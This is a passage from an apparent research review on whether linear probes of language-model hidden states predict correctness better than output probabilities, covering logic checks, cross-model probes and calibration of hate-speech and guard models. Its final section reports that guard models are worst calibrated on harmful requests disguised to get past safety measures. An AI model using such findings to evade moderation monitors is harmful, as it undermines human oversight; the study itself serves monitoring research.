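If a probe mostly tracks the answer the model favors, a user without access to hidden states may find the same evidence in the answer probabilities. Researchers tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters. They asked it to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them false, and it answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of the evidence for this distinction had also reached the model's output, so the uniform YES answers do not mean that it was confined to the hidden states.

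### Building the logical checks

Each check gave the model some premises and a candidate conclusion. The researchers made each false conclusion by changing the meaning of a valid one with a single edit. In an invented example, if the premises imply "Anna is older than Ben", the false conclusion would be "Ben is older than Anna". Such small edits leave few differences in length or vocabulary for a probe to exploit. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.90 on false conclusions that used exactly the same words as the valid ones.

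There were 40 checks for each of 30 logical structures. A structure is a pattern of reasoning that stays the same when the names change, such as "A is older than B, and B is older than C, so A is older than C". The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every structure. A probe that had only learned what false conclusions look like in particular structures would have failed.

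Some of the signal came from the conclusions alone. A probe on hidden states from prompts without the premises reached 0.817, because an edited sentence can sound implausible by itself. Negations were easier to detect this way, at 0.933. When the edit swapped two roles, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model did compare conclusions with premises, but less of the signal came from that comparison than the overall score of 0.964 suggests.

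### A threshold in the wrong place

The model answers YES when its logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, is above zero. The margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered YES every time. But the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and it separated them from false ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

A simple model shows how a good ranking can coexist with useless answers. Suppose the margins of valid and false conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $u$. If the midpoint between the two centres is $k$ standard deviations above the threshold, then

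$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} + k\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - k\right)\right]$$

The offset $k$ affects the accuracy but not the AUROC. For Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers measured a separation of $d = 1.72$, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 and these accuracies:

| Offset $k$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
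| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4.6 | 50% |

The experiment matched the top row. The researchers chose a new threshold on 29 structures, applied it to the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The new threshold was a margin of about 2.93, which means answering YES only when the label probability is above about 95%.

The researchers did not need marked answers to find this threshold. Placing it at the median margin gave the same accuracy, because half of the conclusions were valid. An operator could set a threshold this way only with a good estimate of how common each label is. If 3% of comments are hateful, for instance, the threshold should put roughly 3% of all comments on the hateful side.

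Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the margins rather than improving the model's ability to tell valid from false conclusions. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, so the extra computation probably did more than correct the offset in the margins.

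The offset also depends on how the question is worded. The tests covered 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUROC of the margin changed far less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing and applied to another gave 77% to 83% accuracy when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. An operator who rewrites a prompt should therefore refit the threshold.

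Larger models can also lean towards one answer. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked yes/no questions about the order of people in a line, and the right answer was "yes" for half of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 93.1% of the time when the text used "in front of" and "behind". With "left" and "right", it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions and its accuracy fell to 70.9%. These results come from the answers alone, so they don't show whether the logit margin still ranked the questions well.

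### The probe's advantage in larger models

The researchers repeated the logic experiment with versions of Qwen3 that have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
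| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

For the 8B model, the probe's advantage of 0.008 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.019) is barely distinguishable from zero. The threshold problem has also disappeared by 4B, where about half of the margins are above zero, as they should be. The 8B model's free replies are instead less accurate because 113 of them contain neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem too.

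All three models are small by current standards, and the conclusions are artificial English sentences with clear right answers. So the experiment doesn't show that the gap would be equally small on hate speech, where the evidence is less clear and people dispute the labels.

### Judging a conclusion is not the same as predicting an error

These AUROCs are for predicting $Y$, whether a supplied conclusion is valid, rather than $C$, whether the model's own answer is right. The two coincide for the smallest model because it always answers YES, which is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. Similarly, a Llama model that rarely answered "hateful" would usually be right about harmless texts.

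The uncorrected label probability therefore predicts this model's errors with an AUROC of 0.887. An operator could keep the current threshold and send the YES answers with the lowest probabilities to a reviewer. The probabilities are badly calibrated, since a YES with a probability of 90% is more likely wrong than right, but they rank the answers well.

Correcting the threshold makes the model more accurate but its remaining errors harder to predict. Errors now occur on both sides of the threshold, and the natural confidence score is the margin's distance from the threshold. With the same bell curves, the AUROC of that distance for predicting $C$ is about 0.76, down from 0.89. A much better classifier can therefore have a lower AUROC for correctness, so researchers should report both accuracy and AUROC.

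The published figures for the 4B model allow a rough estimate of how well a probe detects the model's errors. The model got 82 of 1,200 checks wrong, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of those, or 52. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it made 60 errors, 30 on checks the model also got wrong and 30 on checks the model got right. The probe and the model therefore disagreed on 82 checks (52 + 30), and the model was wrong on 52 of them. Sending every disagreement to a reviewer would catch 63% of the model's errors, and 37% of the reviewed answers would be correct. This review would have to catch more errors than a review of the 82 answers with margins closest to the threshold to show that the hidden states are worth using.

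### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model answers badly but might contain better evidence than its answers show, the same measurements can distinguish between three explanations. The test requires texts with reference labels and works as follows.

1. Measure the accuracy of the model's answers.
2. Measure how well the logit margin ranks the texts, and how accurate the answers become with a threshold chosen on separate examples.
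3. Train a probe on hidden states and test it on kinds of text outside its training set.
4. Compare the probe with the margin on the same texts, with a confidence interval for the difference.

| Condition | Model's answers | Logit margin | Probe | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Poor | Good | Little better than the margin | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Poor | Weak | Clearly better than the margin | Hidden states, or a different question |
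| Absent | Poor | Near chance | Near chance | More reasoning, another model or a person |

"Miscalibrated" here means that the threshold is in the wrong place, which is narrower than a general mismatch between probabilities and frequencies. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated in this sense, but the probe's lead of 0.076 means that some evidence was also concealed.

The researchers used mazes to check that the test could give a negative result. They designed the false candidates so that the text alone gave no clue, and a probe without access to the premises scored 0.500, no better than chance. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On mazes of four to six steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe, after 1,600 examples, only 0.581. On mazes of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which suggests that the hidden states contained some evidence missing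 from the margin. The probe doesn't find a strong signal everywhere, which makes its success on the logical conclusions more credible. Still, the hidden states could contain evidence in a more complicated form that a linear probe can't detect.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report what looks like a clear case of hidden states containing answers that the outputs lack. They tested eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' Yes/No answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Platt scaling, which refits the output score with a slope and a constant, hardly helped, so a misplaced threshold doesn't seem to be the cause.

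Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.263 to 0.988 when Ding and Zhang changed the question to offer two written-out causal directions, labelled A and B. A user with only text access could have obtained most of the supposedly hidden evidence this way.

The size of the original gap is also uncertain. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in their main test were partly confounded with question format, so the probe may have recognized the format. They treat their more carefully controlled questions as better support for their claim. On those questions, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's Yes/No answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them.

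Lettered answers are not always safer. In the logic experiment, the researchers also told models to answer "B" if a conclusion was supported and "A" otherwise. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, but anyone with a few labeled examples could detect the reversal and flip the margin's sign.

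### When the visible answer gives the error away

Free-text answers create another problem for claims about hidden states, because a wrong answer may be visibly defective and a probe can predict the error from the answer's length or format. One study demonstrated this by asking models to write their own conclusions, then training probes to predict which were correct.

They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness. When the reference labels came from keyword matching, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe had 0.856. When two stronger language models judged the conclusions instead, the classifier reached 0.947 for the 4B model under a strict standard, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Under a lenient standard, the classifier reached 0.970 and the probe 0.837. Adding the hidden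 states to the ten features did not improve the results.

The models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognize without access to the models' internal states. Keyword matching added to the problem by basing the labels partly on the answer's wording. It marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard.

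Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a broader version of this control. They built the strongest output-side predictor they could, then measured how much hidden states added to it. It combined five kinds of evidence:

- the chosen answer;
- its length and format;
- its text;
- token probabilities and agreement across samples;
- the question.

A separate logistic regression produced a score from each kind of evidence, and another combined the scores. For the comparison, Li and colleagues added a score from a probe on hidden states. All the predictors learned from the same marked answers.

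The table gives AUROCs for predicting models' errors on two kinds of cybersecurity question. In the first, the models recalled the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if the identifier did not exist. In the second, they chose among four options, and the output-side evidence includes the model's full reply.

| Task | Model | Output-side evidence | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
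|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the identifiers, hidden states reached an AUROC above 0.9 but added almost nothing. The identifier alone reached 0.983 for Qwen, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets. On multiple choice, which is closer to classification, hidden states made a small but real contribution.

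Hidden states look more valuable than they are when they are compared with a weak output-side predictor. Llama often added an explanation to its chosen letter, and when Li and colleagues gave the output-side predictor that explanation, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

A one-word label has no informative length or format, so the corresponding control in classification uses features of the input. In the logic experiment, four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe that used hidden states from before the model wrote its conclusion. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that hidden states improved the accuracy of correctness prediction by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper's plausible explanation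 is that a model's hidden states must contain its decision to refuse a question, because the model makes that decision, whereas the truth of its answer also depends on the world. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a stricter control, the hidden states of another model that processes the same question.

### A direction from fifty examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a much larger advantage for hidden states. They gave a model a question followed by one candidate answer and saved the hidden state at the last token, about 70% of the way through the layers. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the one for the right answer. The average of these differences gave a direction $\hat{\delta}$, and a new answer's score was

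$$s = \hat{\delta} \cdot \tilde{h}$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is its hidden state scaled to length one. On 1,999 pairs of a question and an answer from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The log-probability of the answer's text scored 0.578. When the direction chose among the options, it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 10 to 32 percentage points across five models. A direction computed on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, brought gains of 38 to 52 points there.

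The size of this advantage may depend on how the researchers read the model's output. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of scoring multiple-choice answers. In cloze scoring, the researcher appends each option to the question separately and computes the log-probability of its text, so the model never processes the options together. The log-probability score that Armstrong and colleagues used for comparison is a cloze score. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, labeled A, B and so on, and the model's answer is the most probable letter.

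Cloze scoring partly measures how natural an answer's wording is, so a true answer in unusual words can score lower than a false one in familiar words. With lettered options, the model can compare the options before it answers, and each scored answer is a single letter. Some of the direction's lead may come from this weakness in cloze scoring, and a comparison with lettered scoring would test that.

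These results also don't concern the model's own errors, because the dataset supplied the answers. In a separate test, Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to pick one. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. They attribute this result to the difference in format between the short supplied answers and the longer generated ones. If so, a direction learned from short supplied answers is of little use on a model's ordinary replies without new labeled examples.

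### Knowledge that the outputs do not express

A misplaced threshold can't explain every gap between hidden states and outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well models rank different answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every answer's score would change nothing. For each of about 1,700 factual questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. If $A$ is the set of correct answers and $B$ the set of wrong ones, a scoring method $S$ gets

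$$K = \frac{\#\{(a, b) : a \in A,\ b \in B,\ S(a) > S(b)\}}{|A|\,|B|}$$

Each method is measured by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and a probe ranked all eight.

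On average across questions, the probe beat the best output-only score for every model and type of question. The relative gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%. P(True) was always the best output-only score, so asking a model to check an answer was more informative than measuring the probability of generating it.

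For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This is evidence of a limit on generating free text. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to yes/no classification, where both answers are always available and the model assigns each a probability.

Part of the 40% may arise because Gekhman and colleagues trained only the probe on answers marked correct or incorrect. They kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test, so the probe can't have succeeded by memorizing facts about them. A small classifier trained on P(True), the generation probabilities and the answer's visible features would still be a fairer baseline.

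The gain in accuracy was smaller than the gap in ranking. Picking the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave a correct answer on 23.7% of the questions, averaged over the three smaller models. Picking the most probable answer gave 22.3%, and using the model's default answer gave 21.2%.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of a probe's signal on average across 14 models. The remainder depended on the model's architecture and training. Gekhman and colleagues' results also varied by model, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, which suggests that an operator can't assume a gap measured on one model will hold for another.

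## Whether a model's own states reveal more about its errors than another model's

A probe can predict a model's errors well without using anything specific to that model. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and the hidden states of any model that reads a question may reflect how hard it is. *Masked by Consensus* tests this by comparing how well a model's errors can be predicted from its own hidden states and from those of other models given the same question. On ordinary test sets, the other models' states predict its errors about as well as its own do. Its own states have a small advantage on factual questions, but this advantage appears consistently only when the test is limited to questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

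### Borrowing another model's hidden states

The researchers studied three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict the errors of one of them, the target, they took these steps:

1. They had the target answer each question and marked its answers right or wrong.
2. They gave the question alone to a source model and saved its hidden state at the last token, at every fifth layer.
3. They trained a logistic regression on those states to predict whether the *target's* answer was right.
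4. They tested it on other questions and averaged the AUROC over the layers.

The source could be the target, one of the other two models, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors for search and does not answer questions. Every probe learned from the same answers marked correct or incorrect, so none had better labels than the others.

Three of the datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) test factual knowledge. The models answered the HotpotQA questions without the documents that usually come with them. The other two datasets, GSM1K and MATH, contain mathematics problems, for which the models wrote out their working.

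For each target model, the researchers compared its own states with the best outside source. On the full factual test sets, Gemma's own states scored about 0.02 higher. For Llama and Qwen, the difference was between −0.012 and 0.002. In mathematics, the target's own states did not score higher in any of the six comparisons.

Gemma's lead is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because when one model's states were used to predict another model's errors, Gemma's usually worked best too. Gemma's states may represent the questions better than other models' states do.

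### How agreement hides a difference

Any two of these models were usually both right or both wrong on a given question. This happened on 72% of questions in MATH and 83% in HotpotQA, the lowest and highest shares. Evidence that Gemma will fail on a question is therefore also evidence that Llama will, even if that evidence comes from something specific to Gemma.

These ten invented questions have an agreement rate of 80%:

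| Question | Difficulty | Target | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Easy | Right | Right |
| Author of *Hamlet* | Easy | Right | Right |
| Largest planet | Easy | Right | Right |
| Year the Second World War ended | Easy | Right | Right |
| Director of a well-known silent film | Medium | Right | Wrong |
| River through a mid-sized city | Medium | Wrong | Right |
| Mayor of a small town in 1931 | Hard | Wrong | Wrong |
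| Runner-up in a regional chess event | Hard | Wrong | Wrong |
| Length of a minor river | Hard | Wrong | Wrong |
| Birthplace of an obscure botanist | Hard | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose that three probes each detect one thing perfectly: whether the target succeeds, whether the peer succeeds, or how difficult the question is. Their AUROCs for predicting the target's correctness are:

| What the probe detects | All ten questions | The two disagreements |
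|---|---|---|
| The target's success | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The peer's success | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A probe that detects only difficulty does almost as well across all ten questions as one that detects the target's own success. The difference becomes obvious on questions where the target and the source had different results, so the researchers retested their probes, unchanged, on only those questions.

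They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because that would have created a new shortcut. On them, the target is right exactly when the peer is wrong, so a probe trained only on them could predict whether the peer is right, reverse that prediction, and score perfectly without any information about the target.

### An advantage of 5%, or about 0.02

On the disagreements, the target's own states predicted its errors better than the best outside source did in all nine factual comparisons. The table gives the difference in AUROC, with a percentage in brackets.

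| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.023 (5.1%) | 0.032 (6.4%) | 0.016 (3.2%) |
| TriviaQA | 0.034 (6.8%) | 0.018 (3.5%) | 0.015 (3.4%) |
| HotpotQA | 0.025 (4.8%) | 0.020 (4.2%) | 0.015 (3.4%) |

*Masked by Consensus* summarizes this as an advantage of about 5%. That is easy to misread as 0.05 of AUROC, but the percentage is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

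$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The average difference in AUROC is only 0.022. Dividing the two numbers in a cell gives the AUROC of the best outside probe. For Gemma on TriviaQA, this is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, and the probe on Gemma's own states scored about 0.53. Across the nine cells, probes on the target's own states score between about 0.50 and 0.57, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. The advantage is statistically significant, but on these questions even the better probe is only slightly better than chance.

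Averaging over layers makes the advantage look smaller than it is at the most useful depth. The advantage is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and grows towards the end. In a second set of results, apparently from each source's best layer, it reaches 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. By the same calculation, however, the target's own states still score no more than about 0.61 on any factual dataset.

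The pattern across layers fits an explanation based on memory. Early layers mostly represent the wording of the question, which is the same for every model. Later layers also reflect whether the model has retrieved a fact about the person or place in the question, which depends on its training.

The disagreement test may exaggerate how much the target's own states add. In the invented example, detecting the peer's success gives a score of 0, worse than having no information. A real peer probe likely relies partly on this signal, so restricting the test to disagreements can lower its score. The effect is probably modest, since the best outside probes still score between 0.48 and 0.56. Such an effect would also be evidence that the peer's states contain something specific to the peer, but not that the target's states are equally informative about the target.

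In mathematics, the differences in AUROC on problems where the models disagreed ranged from −0.060 to 0.012, with no consistent advantage at any depth. The MATH result is fairly solid, because each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 problems. On GSM1K they disagreed on only 142 to 216, so chance alone could easily change an AUROC by 0.04 or 0.05. The probes also read each model's states before it had written any working, and so before it could have made a mistake there.

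The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both a target and a source. Its own states predicted its errors significantly better than other models' states did on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not on Mintaka. When it served as an outside source, two of the nine original advantages, both on Mintaka, were no longer statistically significant.

The probes seem to rely heavily on the subject of the question. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's states kept 54% to 75% of their performance above chance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they fell to chance, presumably because the difficulty of a word problem depends on its structure. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise attributes much of the reported success in predicting errors to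 features of the question, and finds a substantially smaller contribution from the model after controlling for them.

### Recalling something is not the same as being right

If the model-specific signal reflects retrieval from memory, it should fail when a model retrieves the wrong thing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association, since Obama worked there for years, but the answer is wrong. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland.

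To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then prevented the model from passing information from the subject's name to later words and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as *associated* with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. The model made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and answered the other 3,506 correctly.

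The table gives AUROCs for separating correct answers from each kind of error.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. The page views are good evidence for this. They require no access to the model, yet detect unassociated errors about as well as the answer's probability does, because the model usually lacks knowledge about obscure subjects.

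The contrast is partly due to how the groups were defined. An error counts as unassociated only if the subject's name had a weak influence on the answer, so it's unsurprising that the hidden states for these errors differ from those for correct answers. The probe's 0.69 on associated errors is also well above the 0.49 for probability. The probe may use information that the answer's probability lacks, but it was also trained on 2,000 marked examples, while the probability was used without any training. The study doesn't compare the probe with a trained output-only predictor or with the model's own assessments of its answers.

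These results are compatible with *Masked by Consensus*. Models differ in whether they recall anything about Brenda Johnston, so a model's own states can add information about its errors. Those states add much less when the model confidently recalls the wrong city. This is consistent with Lu's finding that probes often follow a model's assessment of its answer, even when that assessment is wrong.

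### Predicting what a model will do

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared hidden states with output confidence on a task closer to classification. They converted SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, to multiple choice with four options. Gemma 3 27B had to reply with a single number. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states just before that number to predict whether the answer would be correct.

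At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the model's calibrated probability for its chosen option. The hidden states contain at least as much information as the probability, so the probe probably scored lower because it had only about 2,000 questions to learn from. But an operator would also have few questions to train on, and could use the probability without training a probe.

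The study mainly tested whether models use their confidence when deciding not to answer. The researchers offered a fifth option for declining, and either added a "confidence" direction to Gemma's hidden states or subtracted it from them. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they subtracted the most and 7.0% when they added the most.

Hidden states from the version without the fifth option also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers removed what the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence could explain. After the same adjustment, the correctness probe's score predicted declining with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. So the states contained a good deal of extra information about the model's later behavior, but the evidence of correctness in them added nothing to that prediction. Ashok and May's probes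 similarly predicted a model's answers well and its errors poorly.

Researchers disagree even about whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behavior and each other's, and neither was better at predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped others predict it more than explanations from outside models did, even stronger ones. The advantage may come partly from access to the model's written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

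### An outside predictor for a closed classifier

*Masked by Consensus* did not test classification, so applying its findings to tasks such as hate speech detection is an inference. A moderation model is given the whole text, and many of its errors probably come from irony, quotation or an unclear target, which another model reading the same text could also detect. In this respect the task resembles mathematics more than trivia. Comments that depend on a coded insult or a local political reference are an exception, because one model may have learned its meaning and another may not. In those cases, the classifier's own states could reveal that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

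Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide the closest direct evidence in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned whole language models, instead of training small probes, to predict whether answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions were correct. Llama 3 70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy. This comparison proves little by itself because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that called every answer correct would have been about as accurate.

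Their other results are more convincing. They trained Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models and compared it with versions trained on one model's answers.

| Model whose correctness is predicted | AUROC, trained on that model only | AUROC, trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |

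The shared predictor was trained on eight times as many marked answers as each specialized one, which probably explains part of its lead. But it also worked well for Phi-3-mini without being trained on any of that model's answers, so most of what it learned must apply across models.

These predictors usually receive the full written response, which averaged 198 tokens, but a classifier's answer may be a single word. When Xiao and colleagues gave the shared predictor only the question, the chosen letter and the model's name, its AUROC was 0.852, and leaving out the name during training lowered it only to 0.847. An outside model can answer the question itself and check whether the chosen letter matches its answer.

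The same approach could work for a closed moderation model. The operator would mark a few thousand of its decisions as right or wrong, run an open model on the same texts, and train probes on the open model's hidden states. Separate probes for the texts the closed model flagged and those it passed would be sensible, because the same evidence often makes a flag wrong and a pass right. If the closed model reports label probabilities, the operator can add them as evidence specific to that model.

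An operator who has no decisions marked right or wrong could use the method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026). A second model reads the first model's answer, and the score is how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. For a one-word label, this amounts to the probability the second model assigns to that label. Gorbett proposes the method mainly for confident errors, which the first model's own probabilities can't reveal.

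An outside predictor that reads the answer can also judge more than the question's difficulty. *Pinocchio* tested its outside predictor on 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not. The predictor still tended to rank the correct answers above the wrong ones, which a predictor that saw only the question could not have done.

An outside model is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. In the ten invented questions, reviewing the two on which the models disagree would catch only one of the classifier's five errors, because the outside model makes the other four too. A reviewer who used a difficulty score would see those four first, but would miss an error on a text that most models classify correctly.

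## How reliable output confidence is on harmful content

If a moderation model reports token probabilities, its operator can use the probability of the chosen label to predict whether a classification is correct, without any training. On harmful content, this confidence is usually higher than the model's actual accuracy. Adjusting it with a single fitted number can often fix the calibration, but doesn't change which answers rank as more likely to be correct.

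### Three kinds of confidence on implicit hate speech

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, studied implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without slurs or other openly hateful words. They took equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from three datasets and discarded any that contained profanity. Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 then classified the rest. The researchers compared each model's stated confidence, its agreement across several runs, and its label probability.

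Llama 2 and Mixtral often flagged harmless texts that mentioned a minority group or a sensitive subject, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", while GPT-3.5 was more balanced. With one prompt, Mixtral caught 99.8% of the hateful texts in the Latent Hatred dataset but also flagged about 99% of the harmless ones, so its precision was 50.3%. With a prompt that also asked for an explanation, it flagged about 51% of the harmless texts.

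These are GPT-3.5's results on the hardest and the easiest dataset:

| Confidence | Latent Hatred, AUROC | Latent Hatred, ECE | ToxiGen, AUROC | ToxiGen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.580 | 0.054 | 0.788 | 0.144 |
| Agreement | 0.575 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.035 |
| Label probability | 0.667 | 0.151 | 0.959 | 0.045 |

Label probability had the highest AUROC for every model on every dataset. The method with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) varied, because each method's scores stayed in a narrow range regardless of how hard the texts were. Stated confidence tended to be around 70% to 80%, and agreement above 90%. Scores near 75% give a low ECE when the model is right about 70% of the time, but a high one when it is nearly always right. Mixtral's stated confidence on Latent Hatred had an ECE of only 0.080 but an AUROC of 0.500, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing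 right answers from wrong ones.

The prompt may have caused some of the bunching. It included six worked examples with stated confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, which average 73%, and the models may have imitated them.

### Nine guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label a chatbot's incoming prompts or outgoing replies as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. A guard model begins its output with a verdict, and its confidence is the label probability of that verdict. This is the larger of $P(\text{unsafe})$ and $P(\text{safe})$ after the two are rescaled to sum to one, so it is always at least 0.5. For example, if the logits are 5 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the verdict is "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.982.

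The table gives the expected calibration error. The last two columns cover harmful requests disguised to get past safety measures and the replies to them. Three of the guards judge only replies.

| Guard | Prompts | Replies | Disguised prompts | Replies to disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.693 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.596 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 | 0.462 | 0.208 |
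| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.404 | 0.215 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.544 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 | 0.349 | 0.131 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 0.280 | – | 0.271 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 0.178 | – | 0.198 |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 | – | 0.129 |

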